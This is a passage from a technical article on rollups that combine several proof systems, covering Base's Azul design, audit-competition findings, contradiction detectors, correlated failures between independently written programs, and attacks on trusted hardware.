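The limit on ZK votes is a judgment about the technology at the time. Buterin gave two reasons for it in March 2025. Different ZK systems share code, so one bug might affect several, and an attacker who finds a bug in one system might keep it secret until a bug turns up in another. In the later post on withdrawal windows, he also accepts a combination of one optimistic and two ZK systems. That removes both the limit and the TEE, so the result doesn't depend on any chip maker. It is a better design if the two ZK systems fail separately. The Ethereum Foundation's December 2026 warning about the BN254 curve, which many ZK systems share, is a good reason not to assume that they fail separately.

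The result also depends on there being three votes. The three inequalities still hold if the optimistic system gets no vote, which leaves a 2-of-2 of ZK and TEE. This is just as fast and is essentially Drake's design. The optimistic vote keeps the rollup running when one of the fast systems fails. The votes must also be whole numbers. If ZK has one and a half votes, the TEE half a vote and the optimistic system one, all three inequalities hold, but nothing can pass without ZK. So the argument supports equal votes only if the rollup must also survive the loss of any single system, which is a sensible requirement but isn't among the inequalities.

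Base took inspiration from the roadmap but chose a different rule, under which a single TEE or ZK proof is enough after a longer wait.

Buterin also allowed the optimistic system to settle disputes with a ZK proof. Instead of playing the bisection game, a challenger would prove the correct root in one round, using a different ZK system. To steal money, Mallory would then need a soundness bug in the system that approved her root and a completeness failure in the system that challengers use. Buterin considered this combination much less likely than two soundness bugs. That is plausible if one shared mistake would tend to make both systems accept false claims. It is less convincing for unrelated bugs, since Hochrainer and colleagues found more completeness bugs than soundness bugs in the zkVMs they tested. An attacker may also be able to trigger a completeness failure on purpose.

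### Two valid proofs of different results

Using several proof systems can also reveal that one of them is broken. If everyone starts from the same state and runs the same transactions in the same order, only one state root is correct. So at least one system has a bug if two systems approve different roots for the same data, and a single system is unsound if it accepts proofs of two different roots. A contract on Ethereum can detect either problem by checking both proofs and comparing the roots, without knowing which root is right.

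The contract then needs a rule for how to respond. The 2022 slides included an automatic rule that switches off any prover that has passed two conflicting roots, or through which no message has passed for seven days. In *Proposed milestones for rollups taking off training wheels*, Buterin likewise counted a week without a valid proof as a reason for the council to step in. A week without a proof is weaker evidence of a fault than two conflicting roots, because the people running the prover may have stopped.

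The council's powers to intervene can be wide or narrow. The 2022 proposal temporarily gave the council control when a prover contradicted itself. *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) is stricter, allowing a Stage 2 council to act only on provable bugs, and then only by choosing one of the proposed answers.

Suppose the ZK system approves Mallory's root, which pays her 1,000 ether, and the optimistic system approves the true one. The council can pick either root, but it can't write a new one that pays its own members. An honest council would recompute the transactions, which are public, and choose the true root. A dishonest one could still side with Mallory, so the restriction doesn't help much against a council working with somebody who can forge any root. It helps more with minor bugs. If the two systems disagree only about how to round a fee, a dishonest council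 can at worst choose the wrong rounding.

L2BEAT's Stage 2 rule is more permissive, because it allows an instant upgrade once a contract has detected a bug. A council with that power could respond to the rounding error by replacing the contract and taking everyone's deposits, but it could also repair the bug. A council that can only choose between the proposed roots cannot repair the bug, and it has no correct option if both roots are false.

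### Polygon zkEVM's emergency mode

L2BEAT's example of such a detector is Polygon zkEVM, a rollup that used validity proofs. Polygon's *Emergency state* describes how it worked. A root with a valid proof could still be pending, meaning that the contract hadn't yet made it final. Anyone could then submit a proof that the same batches of transactions led to a different root. If the contract verified that proof too, it entered the emergency state.

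The emergency state stopped the bridge and the sequencing of new batches. Outsiders could no longer submit proofs or force transactions through. Only the trusted aggregator, a prover with special rights, could finalize further roots or replace the disputed one. It had to supply a proof for its replacement, but the verifier that checked it had just accepted proofs of two conflicting roots, so the proof offered little safeguard and users in practice had to trust the aggregator.

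Polygon's system used code to detect bugs but left the repair to a privileged operator, instead of having a council choose between two roots. The contract's owner could also declare the emergency state at any time, and anyone could trigger it if a batch had gone unproved for a week.

Blockworks' *Polygon unpacks zkEVM outage and ‘emergency’ upgrade* reports that the rollup entered the emergency state on 23 March 2024 after it stopped processing blocks. Ethereum had replaced some of its recent blocks with a different version, and Polygon's software mishandled the change and began processing batches with wrong timestamps. The incident shows that Polygon could stop the chain and upgrade it, but it did not test the contradiction detector, since no contradiction was involved.

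Polygon has since shut down the rollup. According to Polygon's *zkEVM*, the rollup stopped producing blocks on 3 July 2026, and people who held assets there in their own wallets can recover them through a claims page.

### False alarms

A contradiction detector can have bugs. In late 2025, OpenZeppelin's *Taiko Shasta Protocol Audit* examined a detector in a new version of the contracts for the rollup Taiko. The detector was meant to block a root forever if a conflicting proof arrived. But it compared whole records rather than just state roots, and those records included payments that depended on who had submitted the proof and when. Two honest provers who agreed could therefore appear to conflict if one submitted just before a deadline and the other just after it. An attacker could also cause a conflict by proving a block by itself after an honest prover had proved it as part of a group.

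A separate bug kept the block from taking effect, but OpenZeppelin warned that fixing that bug would have let these false alarms freeze the chain. Real conflicts would also have caused trouble, because the contract kept accepting new batches it couldn't finalize, until it had no room left. Even an upgrade couldn't discard batches built on a root that turned out to be wrong.

Taiko decided to remove the detector and look for conflicts before anyone posts a proof to Ethereum. That avoids the freeze, but the contract no longer produces the public evidence that would justify a council's intervention at Stage 2. Comparing only the roots, as Polygon did, seems a better way to avoid such false alarms, though the contract would still need a safe way to resume after a freeze.

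A bug in the contract that counts the votes can also let a false root through, even if every proof system works. *Multi-Verifiers as a Hedge Against Validating Bridge Implementation Vulnerabilities* proposes writing the bridge contract twice, in two programming languages, and proceeding only when both versions give the same answer. A small contract must still compare the answers, and if the specification is wrong, two versions that follow it correctly will give the same wrong answer.

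### A false proof that nobody contradicts

If Mallory submits a forged proof, the contract detects a conflict only if somebody proves a different root for the same transactions. Anyone who re-runs the transactions can see that her root is wrong, but to trigger an alarm like Polygon's, they must produce a valid proof of the right one. That takes a working prover, enough computing power and a batch that the prover can handle.

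A contradiction also has to appear before the funds are withdrawn. In Buterin's design, a root with both ZK and TEE approval becomes final at once, which leaves no time to contradict it. The detector can therefore help only with roots that have a waiting period before they become final.

Voting can keep a bug hidden for longer. A commenter on Drake's proposal pointed out that if a ZK system is the only thing protecting the money, someone who finds a bug in it will probably attack early, while the rollup is still small. With a second check in place, that person gains nothing from the bug until they can break the other system too, and by then the rollup may hold far more money. In response, Drake suggested a bounty for breaking either system by itself, growing by, for example, 10 ether a day. After a year it would reach 3,650 ether, which might persuade someone who can break one system to claim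 the bounty instead of waiting until they can break both.

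## How do rollups with several proof systems work in practice?

Base replaced its optimistic proof system in late May 2026, in an upgrade called Azul. The rollup held about $4.38 billion at the time, according to The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization*. Under the old system, a false root became final unless a challenger defeated it in a bisection game. Base says a dispute could take dozens of transactions and required hundreds of ether in bonds if played to the end. An attacker with enough money could have proposed more false roots than honest challengers could afford to fight.

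Every proposed root now needs a proof from the start. This can be either a signature from an enclave (Amazon's version of a TEE) or a ZK proof made with the zkVM SP1. A contract on Ethereum called AggregateVerifier checks both kinds. It accepts a root after five days if one kind of proof supports it, and after one day if both do.

### From 600 blocks to a payout

In the usual case, a proposal goes through these steps:

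1. A proposer takes the next 600 blocks, about 20 minutes of activity, and asks an enclave to re-execute them.
2. The enclave executes the blocks and signs the resulting root with a key that never leaves it. The signature also covers 20 intermediate roots, one for every 30 blocks.
3. The proposer compares the result with its own copy of the chain. It then sends the root and the signature to Ethereum with a bond of 0.05 ether. This opens a dispute game, a small contract that keeps track of this one proposal.
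4. The game verifies the signature, and the five-day wait begins. If somebody adds a ZK proof of the same root, the wait shrinks to one day.
5. After the wait, anyone can close the game, and users can withdraw against the root.

On OP Mainnet, Alice's seven-day wait starts only when she submits her Merkle proof. On Base, the wait now applies to the root rather than to her proof, so she doesn't have to wait again if the root is already final.

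The two kinds of proof are open to different people. L2BEAT's *Base Chain* sets out who controls what:

| Action | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Propose a root with an enclave signature | Proposers and enclaves on a list that Coinbase, the company behind Base, controls |
| Propose a root with a ZK proof | Anyone |
| Support or contest an enclave's root with a ZK proof | Anyone |
| Cancel a proposal or replace AggregateVerifier | Coinbase and Base's security council, acting together |

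Coinbase controls the list, but a dispute game accepts an enclave's signature only if the fingerprint of the enclave's program matches the one set for that game. To register an enclave, an operator needs a statement signed by Amazon, less than an hour old, that gives this fingerprint and the enclave's public key. Base's contracts check the statement. Users must still trust Amazon, which makes the enclaves, runs them in its data centers and signs the statements about them. If somebody revokes one of Amazon's certificates, enclaves that registered with it earlier stay authorized to sign until someone removes them separately.

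Running a ZK prover requires no permission. According to Base's *ZK Prover*, an operator needs access to Ethereum's and Base's data, an Ethereum account, and either its own proving computers or a connection to SP1's proving network. Each proof names the account that will submit it, so nobody else can copy a pending proof and collect the reward.

Few proposals get a ZK proof. Base (2026) says users rarely get the one-day wait because the proof costs too much to generate, though it gives no figure. Most withdrawals therefore depend on an enclave's signature alone, and L2BEAT's record for July 2026 shows only two registered enclaves. New roots usually arrive less than an hour apart, but on 8 October 2026 they stopped for more than 23 hours. Nobody posted the next root during that time, although anyone with a ZK prover could have.

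### When proofs conflict

A challenger who re-runs the transactions and finds a false root looks for the first wrong intermediate root and submits a ZK proof of the correct one. This proof covers 30 blocks instead of all 600. A ZK proof overrules an enclave, but not the reverse. The game then stays open for seven days in case the challenge itself relies on a forged proof. If nobody refutes the challenge, the proposal fails and the challenger receives the 0.05-ether bond.

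If two proofs of the same kind support different roots for the same blocks, the game drops the proof it had accepted, and the verifier for that kind of proof stops working for every game until someone upgrades the system. Base calls this a soundness alert. Unlike Polygon zkEVM's emergency mode, it switches off only one proof system and leaves the rest of the rollup running.

By disabling the ZK verifier, the alert also prevents outsiders from proposing roots or contesting an enclave's root. Anyone who finds a ZK soundness bug can trigger the alert deliberately by proving two different roots for the same blocks. Until the verifier is repaired, Base can still contradict a false enclave signature with one from another enclave, and Coinbase and the council can cancel proposals, but users have to rely on these parties to act.

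The rules give Mallory these options:

| What Mallory has | Her false root becomes final after | Who can stop her |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen enclave key and an approved proposer's account | 5 days | Anyone with a ZK proof, Base with another enclave, or Coinbase and the council |
| A ZK soundness bug | 5 days | Anyone with a conflicting ZK proof, or Coinbase and the council |
| All of these | 1 day | Coinbase and the council, or provers who contradict both of her proofs |

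### Why one proof is weaker than two

To attack Base's one-day withdrawals, someone would have to defeat several proof systems at once, as The Defiant reported, but an attacker who can wait five days needs to defeat only one. To stop this, somebody has to notice the forged proof and act in time. If Base always required both proofs, a root with one forged proof would never become final, even if nobody noticed it.

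Suppose again that each system has a 5% chance of containing a soundness bug that Mallory can use, and that the two fail independently. If Base required both proofs, her chance of success would be 0.25%. Under Base's actual rule, she can also succeed when exactly one system is broken, which has a 9.5% chance (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), if nobody stops her within five days. If defenders fail one time in ten, also an assumption, this adds 0.95 percentage points to the 0.25%, for a total of about 1.2%, nearly five times the risk of requiring both. If nobody is watching, the risk is 9.75%, the same as under a plain 1-of-2 rule.

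Buterin's roadmap is stricter than Base when a root has only one approval, because the optimistic dispute game must also favor the root. Base has no third system, so the root passes there if nobody objects.

Base has reasons to accept one proof. If it required both, it would have to pay for a ZK proof of every block, and a failure of either system would stop withdrawals. AggregateVerifier has a setting for the number of proofs a root needs, which Base has set to one and could raise to two. But Meadowlark14896 (2026) reported in *74911 sc low aggregateverifier bond permanently locked when proof threshold 2* that if the setting were two and an alert disabled one verifier, a game could never finish and its bond would stay locked. A system that required both proofs would need a way to recover when a verifier is disabled.

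Base wants to rely on ZK proofs alone once they are cheap enough and it trusts them more. A soundness fix to SP1 illustrates why it doesn't do so yet. Because of that fix, the rules of the audit competition before Azul's launch specified SP1 version 6.0.2 or later.

### What the audit competition found

The bug-bounty platform Immunefi ran the competition from 21 April to 4 May 2026 on code that Base had deployed to a test network. Immunefi's *Audit Comp* (2026) lists 190,000 lines of code and prize pools of $250,000. The competition excluded the ZK prover's constraints, so the entrants mostly looked at the code that connects the proof systems to the rest of Base.

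One flaw concerned the price of blobs, the packages of data that rollups post to Ethereum. Contracts on Ethereum can look up the current price. Base has no blobs of its own, so on Base the lookup always returns 1. *75413 sc high zk proof executor derives blobbasefee* (Brainiac5, 2026) reported that the ZK program instead calculated the price from a field in the previous block's header, using Ethereum's formula. Base had reused that field to record how much data its transactions take up, so after a block with a lot of data, the ZK program could arrive at a price above 1.

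An attacker could exploit this with a contract that does nothing if the price is 1 and otherwise withdraws 1 ether. The contract keeps its ether on the real chain but withdraws it in the ZK program's version of the same block, which results in a valid proof of a withdrawal that never happened. Brainiac5 ran the contract under both prices to show the difference. A second test put the forged root through the dispute game and the bridge, which paid out 1 ether, but it used a simplified verifier instead of a real SP1 proof. The bug's published severity is high.

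The enclave had the same fault. remot3 (2026), in *74760 bc medium state root derivation divergence*, found that the enclave's code would calculate a price of 5 for a real block from the test network. If a contract stored that price, the enclave would compute a different state root from the real chain's and would not sign the real one. The severity is medium, since remot3 described a stall, not a theft. Both reports cite the same lines in the same source file.

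One mistake could stop both systems from approving the true root while allowing a ZK proof of a false one. The soundness alert would not have helped, because it requires a second ZK proof with a different result, and every honest prover running that program would have reached the same false root. Requiring both proofs would have given some protection, because only approved proposers can use an enclave's signature, and they compare its result with the real chain first. The enclave itself would probably have signed the false root if someone had requested a signature.

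Another entrant, Oxodus (2026), showed in *75533 bc high sp1 prover precompile map drops jovian cap* that the ZK program had a fault the enclave did not share. Base limits the input to a pairing check, one of Ethereum's built-in cryptographic functions, to 81,984 bytes, but the ZK program had no limit. It also charged 3,450 units of gas, the measure of computation, for a signature check for which Base charges 6,900. A contract that used an oversized input or checked its remaining gas could therefore behave differently on Base and in the proof. The severity is again high. Here, requiring both proofs would have stopped a theft, because the enclave applied the correct limit and price.

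The competition also revealed a medium-severity fault in the process for contesting roots. In *75113 sc medium zk challenge proofs use 10 block intermediate roots* (2026), Brainiac5 described a mismatch between the ZK prover and AggregateVerifier. For a 30-block challenge, the prover recorded roots after blocks 10, 20 and 30 and hashed all three, while the contract hashed only the root after block 30. The hashes differed, so the contract would reject an honest challenger's valid proof. In Brainiac5's simulation, a false root then became final after the waiting period. When the simulated prover hashed only the last root, the same challenge succeeded.

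These ratings are weak evidence of how well the code would work without human intervention. Immunefi's rules allowed Base to downgrade a report that assumed nobody would manually cancel an invalid proposal. That is reasonable for a Stage 1 rollup, whose council can cancel one. If Base reaches Stage 2 and gives up that power, a fault rated medium in 2026 could become critical.

The reports recommend fixes but do not record whether Base made them. For the hashing mismatch, Brainiac5 suggested that challengers give the prover the expected distance between the roots. Base's ZK Prover documentation still lists no proof-request field for this, although Base could have changed the prover's built-in setting instead. L2BEAT's records show that Base replaced the ZK programs in July and September 2026. Either update could have included the fixes, but a new program hash doesn't show which bugs Base fixed.

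### The contract that counts the proofs

AggregateVerifier had a flaw of its own, which Brainiac5 described in *75502 sc low nullified zk verifier does not invalidate prior zk games* (2026). A soundness alert stopped the contract from accepting new proofs from a broken system, but earlier proposals kept the proofs it had already accepted. With a ZK soundness bug, Mallory could use this as follows:

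1. She opens one dispute game with a forged proof of a root that pays her.
2. She opens a second game and contradicts her own proof there, which sets off the alert and disables the ZK verifier.
3. Honest provers try to refute the root in the first game, but the contract now refuses their ZK proofs too.
4. The first game's waiting period ends, its root becomes final and the bridge pays her.

Brainiac5's test followed the same sequence with a simplified verifier, and the bridge paid out 1 ether. Any honest prover could have stopped the first game before the alert, but afterwards only a manual cancellation could have. The published severity is low, presumably because the attack needs a forged ZK proof and the competition's rules assumed that Base would step in.

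Base's current contract specification still says that a game can finish once it has enough accepted proofs and its waiting period has ended. It does not mention checking whether the verifier behind those proofs has since been disabled. If the contract follows the specification, the flaw may still be there.

A third proof system wouldn't necessarily fix a problem like this, because every proof passes through the same contract. The false alarms in Taiko's detector also came from the code that compared proofs. Auditors therefore need to examine the contract that counts proofs at least as carefully as any one proof system.

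### Designs without Base's second proof

OP Succinct and Kailua are simpler alternatives to Base's system that accept roots optimistically and use ZK proofs for disputes. Base says both need much smaller bonds than a full bisection game, though challengers still need time to respond. Both avoid the expense of proving every block, but the correct outcome of a dispute depends on the ZK system being sound.

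Base's ZK program is a modified version of OP Succinct. L2BEAT lists Base, Mantle, Celo, X Layer and Morph as users of the same SP1 verifier code on Ethereum. A soundness bug in that verifier could affect all five chains, although only Base is listed as having an enclave as a second route to finality.

### Ethereum's plan to check several proofs

Ethereum may use several proofs for its own blocks. Its validators, the computers that vote on new blocks, normally re-execute every transaction. In July 2025, Sophia Gold proposed on the Ethereum Foundation's blog letting validators check proofs instead. *On Ethereum Prover Market Design* (maryam and mike, 2025) quotes the plan, under which each validator would check several proofs, "let's say three", from different zkVMs.

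Each zkVM would also run a different implementation of Ethereum's rules. This matters for faults like the fee bug on Base, where the enclave and the ZK program both relied on the same faulty file. If one implementation got a fee wrong, the other two would probably produce a different result. The quoted plan leaves open whether two or all three of the proofs would have to agree.

Each validator would count the proofs with its own software, so there would be no equivalent of AggregateVerifier. A counting error in one program could lead the validators that use it to accept an invalid block, but validators that use other programs or still re-execute transactions could reject it. A rollup cannot spread the risk this way as easily, because its deposits sit in one bridge contract that must produce a single result.

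Checking the proofs would take fairly little bandwidth. maryam and mike cite an estimate of 300 kilobytes for the proof of one block. Three such proofs every 12 seconds, the time between Ethereum blocks, would come to 75 kilobytes per second. Making the proofs is harder. Kadianakis reported a proving time of 16 seconds in 2025, which was still longer than the gap between blocks, and every block would need three proofs.

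Somebody also has to pay the provers. If Ethereum required proofs, a validator that proposed a block without them would lose its whole reward. That reward can be large; one block in July 2025 was worth 212 ether. maryam and mike compare two ways for the validator to buy a proof. They set the cost of making one proof at 1 and call the value of the block *V*.

In a lottery, anyone may make the proof, and the validator pays a prize to one randomly chosen prover among those who deliver it. For a block worth *V*, the best prize is about ln *V*. With *n* provers, each then makes the proof with a probability of about ln *V* / *n*, so the chance that nobody does is roughly (1 − ln *V* / *n*)ⁿ, which is close to 1/*V* when there are many provers. For a block worth 1,000, the prize is about 6.9 and the chance of getting no proof is about 0.1%.

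The alternative is to choose provers in advance and make each put up a deposit *B*, which the validator keeps if the prover fails to deliver. To protect itself fully, the validator must hire *V* / (*B* + 1) provers, rounded up, at a price of 1 each. For the same block, one prover is enough if the deposit is 999. If the deposit is 9, the validator needs 100 provers, and the lottery is far cheaper. The two methods cost about the same when the deposit is *V* / ln *V*, here about 145.

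The model covers buying a single proof. If Ethereum required proofs from three zkVMs, the validator would have to buy all three, and a shortage of provers for any one could make it lose the block. maryam and mike also question whether Ethereum needs such a market, since the specialized companies that assemble most of the valuable blocks could prove those blocks themselves.

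## Do separate proof systems fail separately?

Two proof systems that each fail 5% of the time will fail together 0.25% of the time only if their failures are independent. Engineers have argued about this assumption since the late 1970s, when some proposed having several teams write the same program and comparing the results, a method called N-version programming. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed for too long. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Both systems stop when the two programs disagree, as a 2-of-2 rollup does, so neither protects against a mistake that is in both programs.

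### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of the assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. The students wrote 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more random inputs and compared its answers with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

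Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 0.07% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear on these points and blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge. The common faults in their first analysis all involved programs from both universities, and even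 the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others.

Voting still helped a lot. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that the average 2-of-3 group was about ten times as reliable as the average single program. By Knight and Leveson's counts, an average program failed roughly 700 times per million inputs, and an average group of three failed 37 times. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed about once per million. So voting removed about 95% of the failures but left over thirty times as many as independence would have. Some groups of three did worse than some single programs.

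Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment, saying that its student programmers had worked too casually on too small a program and that experiments at UCLA had produced different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they could find no test for independence in the UCLA work. Their own programs had also failed less often than the UCLA programs with published failure rates. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, using methods close to those the critics recommended, had meanwhile confirmed Knight and Leveson's result.

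Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the failing programs make similar errors, and otherwise gives no answer. Knight and Leveson replied that giving no answer is also a failure. Joseph's objection matters more for rollups than it did for aircraft, because a stall is much less serious for a rollup than a theft.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

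Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen team writes a program that fails on input *x*. Two isolated teams both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². To get the chance that both fail on a random input *X*, take the average over all inputs:

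E[θ(*X*)²] = (E[θ(*X*)])² + Var[θ(*X*)]

The first term on the right is the result under independence. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

Suppose every team's program handles 99% of inputs correctly, but each of the remaining inputs makes half of the programs fail. The average program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs. Instead, they both fail on 0.25%, which is 100 times as many. Any input that makes the first program fail must be a hard one, so the second program has a 50% chance of failing on it too.

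On very hard inputs, a majority vote fails more often than a single program. If 70% of teams would get an input wrong, a single program fails on it 70% of the time, but at least two of three programs fail on it 78% of the time.

The result is less gloomy if the teams use different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each method its own difficulty function. With methods A and B, the chance that both programs fail becomes:

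E[θ_A(*X*) θ_B(*X*)] = E[θ_A(*X*)] E[θ_B(*X*)] + Cov[θ_A(*X*), θ_B(*X*)]

The covariance can be negative. If the 1% of inputs that are hard for method A don't overlap with the 1% that are hard for method B, no input makes both programs fail, which is better than if they failed independently. This is a good reason to choose proof systems that work differently, since hiring a second team to build the same kind of system may help much less.

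Separating development teams has drawbacks, though. Salako and Strigini's *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures* (2013) extends the two models to teams that receive the same corrections or use the same tests. A correction to the specification can remove a mistake from every version, but it can also lead all the teams to see the problem in the same way. Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 partly because isolating the teams would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Complete isolation would also be a bad idea for teams that build provers, because a bug report from one team may help another find a similar bug.

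### What two proof systems share

Knight and Leveson's students shared little beyond a specification, some tests and their tools. Two proof systems on one rollup can have much more in common:

- **The specification.** Both systems follow the same rules for executing transactions. If a rule is wrong, both follow the wrong rule.
- **The execution client.** This is the program that applies the rules. On Base, the enclave and the ZK program used the same faulty fee calculation.
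- **Cryptographic code.** One of the flaws that GitLab lists for early versions of SP1 involved Plonky3, a library that other zkVMs use too.
- **Mathematical assumptions.** Many ZK systems rely on the BN254 curve for the short proof they send to Ethereum. Baird (2026), in *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps*, reports that developers are testing quantum-resistant signatures. If all proof systems adopt the same new scheme, they will again depend on one assumption.
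- **Auditors.** The same firm may review both systems and overlook the same kind of mistake twice. GitLab's list includes an SP1 soundness bug in code that had already gone through an audit.

Many chains may also use the same zkVM. Base and four other chains, for example, use one SP1 verifier. This doesn't make a second proof system on any of those chains less useful, but it makes a bug more valuable to an attacker. The Hacker News' *Cosmos EVM Flaw Exploited* (2026) reports that in August 2026 attackers used a flaw in shared execution software on six blockchains, none of which were rollups.

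Buterin had two worries about pairing ZK systems. They might share code, and an attacker who found a bug in one could keep it secret until a bug turned up in the other. In *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap*, he considered a ZK system and an optimistic system a much safer pair because they are "so fundamentally different". For example, an optimistic system can settle disputes with a bisection game, which needs neither constraints nor an elliptic-curve proof.

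That argument is right about the proof systems themselves, but it doesn't cover the program they both check. The table shows whether a flaw affects one or both systems in a pair, assuming both zkVMs use the same curve.

| Flaw | Two zkVMs, same client | Two zkVMs, different clients | zkVM and TEE, same client | zkVM and bisection game, different clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule in the specification | Both | Both | Both | Both |
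| Bug in one client | Both | One | Both | One |
| Broken elliptic curve | Both | Both | One | One |
| Missing constraint in one zkVM | One | One | One | One |

Base's two proof systems share a client. Ethereum's plan for several zkVMs uses different clients, but a break in one elliptic curve could still compromise all the proofs if they all relied on it. A rollup therefore gets the most protection by varying both the client and the kind of proof.

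Even two proof systems that share nothing have a weakness that Knight and Leveson's experiment couldn't reveal. Two clients that miscalculate pass a false root only if they get the same wrong result from the same transactions. But a missing constraint in a proof system may let Mallory choose the root. She can then use one bug to prove her root in the first system and an unrelated bug to prove the same root in the second, as long as she knows both bugs while neither has been fixed.

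The experiment also used random inputs. A program that fails on one input in a million rarely fails in ordinary use, but an attacker can search for that input and submit it.

### How much a few shared failures matter

Reliability engineers have a simple formula for common causes. Let *p* be the chance that one system fails, and let β be the share of those failures that come from a cause affecting both systems. The chance that both fail is then about:

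β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

If *p* is 5% and β is 0.1, the common cause contributes 0.5% to the chance that both systems fail. Each system also has a 4.5% chance of failing for its own reasons, which adds 0.045², or about 0.2%. The total is about 0.7%, nearly three times the 0.25% expected if the systems failed independently.

| Share of failures with a common cause | 2-of-2 passes a false root | 2-of-3 passes a false root |
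|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.73% |
| 1% | 0.30% | 0.76% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 1.09% |
| 30% | 1.62% | 1.86% |
| 50% | 2.56% | 2.68% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

The right-hand column assumes that a common cause affects all three systems.

Adding more proof systems doesn't remove the risk of failures they all share. If a tenth of failures are common to all systems, requiring a third approval only lowers the risk from 0.70% to 0.51%, and adding more systems can't bring it below 0.5%. A rollup team that already has two systems would probably do better to spend its money on a second client or a different cryptographic library than on another prover with the same parts.

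Nobody knows the value of β for any pair of proof systems. The figure of one tenth is only an example, and testing is unlikely to provide a better one. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that engineers need about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails no more than once in a thousand uses. Showing with the same confidence that two programs fail together no more than once in a million uses would take about 4.6 million tests. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at very high levels of reliability.

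### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

Pairing a TEE with a ZK system seems sensible because breaking a chip and finding a missing constraint take different skills. But in autumn 2025, three groups of researchers showed that breaking the chips was cheaper than many people had assumed. Each group put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's processor and its memory.

The processor encrypts the data it writes to memory, but on these chips the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An attacker who watches the memory traffic can recognize repeated values and work out secrets from them. The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks recovered the keys that Intel chips use to sign statements about what code they ran. Someone with such a key can sign false statements, and the signatures still look genuine. A third attack, Battering RAM, redirected memory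 addresses so the attacker could read or replace protected data.

| Attack | Type of memory | Affected hardware | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise protection against this kind of physical attack. TEE.fail works against both companies' chips, so using one of each would give a rollup much less protection than it might seem.

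The attacker needs physical access to a server, so it matters who owns the machines. If anyone can register a chip at home, any registered owner can take their own chip apart. Registering hundreds of SGX chips, as Drake suggested, would make a stall less likely, but a thief would need the key from only one. The three attacks did not target Amazon's enclaves, which Base uses. Outsiders also can't easily attach a board to a server in Amazon's data center, although Amazon could.

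A weak TEE can still be more useful than a second ZK system. Suppose the TEE fails 20% of the time and the ZK system 5% of the time, for unrelated reasons. They then fail together 1% of the time. Two ZK systems that each fail 5% of the time fail together less often only if fewer than about a sixth of their failures have a common cause. The TEE loses much of this advantage if it runs the same client as the ZK system.

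### Two flaws found in zkVM software in 2026

The OpenVM flaw that Chaliasos and Pham reported in July was in a library for pairing checks, calculations that programs use to verify certain signatures and proofs. To save work, the library let the prover supply a number that rescales an intermediate result. This is safe only if the number belongs to a restricted set whose members cancel out in the last step. The library didn't properly check that the number was in this set, so a dishonest prover could make any false pairing equation appear true.

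OpenVM's proving system worked correctly. It could prove that the faulty library had run and returned "true", but only programs that used the library were at risk. A second zkVM with its own pairing code would probably have rejected the false result. OpenVM fixed the library in version 1.6.0.

In September, *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) described a similar mistake in another zkVM, Miden. Miden failed to check a value from the prover, so a dishonest prover could have forged signatures and stolen from account holders. Two teams with different code had both trusted a number from the prover. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation well, because checking such numbers is hard for anyone who builds a zkVM.

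The other flaw was in SP1. According to EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026), a proof could declare dimensions for a block of data that didn't match its contents. Different stages of the verifier could then work on inconsistent inputs and approve an invalid computation. The flaw affected versions 6.0.0 to 6.8.0, but only when someone gave certain intermediate proofs directly to SP1's own Rust verifier. It did not affect Groth16 or Plonk proofs, the short forms in which SP1 proofs normally reach Ethereum. Succinct, the company behind SP1, found one affected deployment, its own prover network, and updated it.

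Six months earlier, SP1 had the reverse problem. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40323* (2026) describes a flaw that could let SP1's recursive verifier, which checks proofs inside other proofs, accept a proof that the Rust verifier would reject. So SP1 had two verifiers doing much the same job, each with its own flaw. Comparing their results could have exposed the April flaw.

But versions 6.0.0 to 6.0.2 had both flaws at once. If a rollup had used two separate proof systems with flaws like these, an attacker who knew about both could have forged a proof in each system. This is Buterin's second worry, and it could happen even if the systems shared no code.

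### Does AI help defenders or attackers more?

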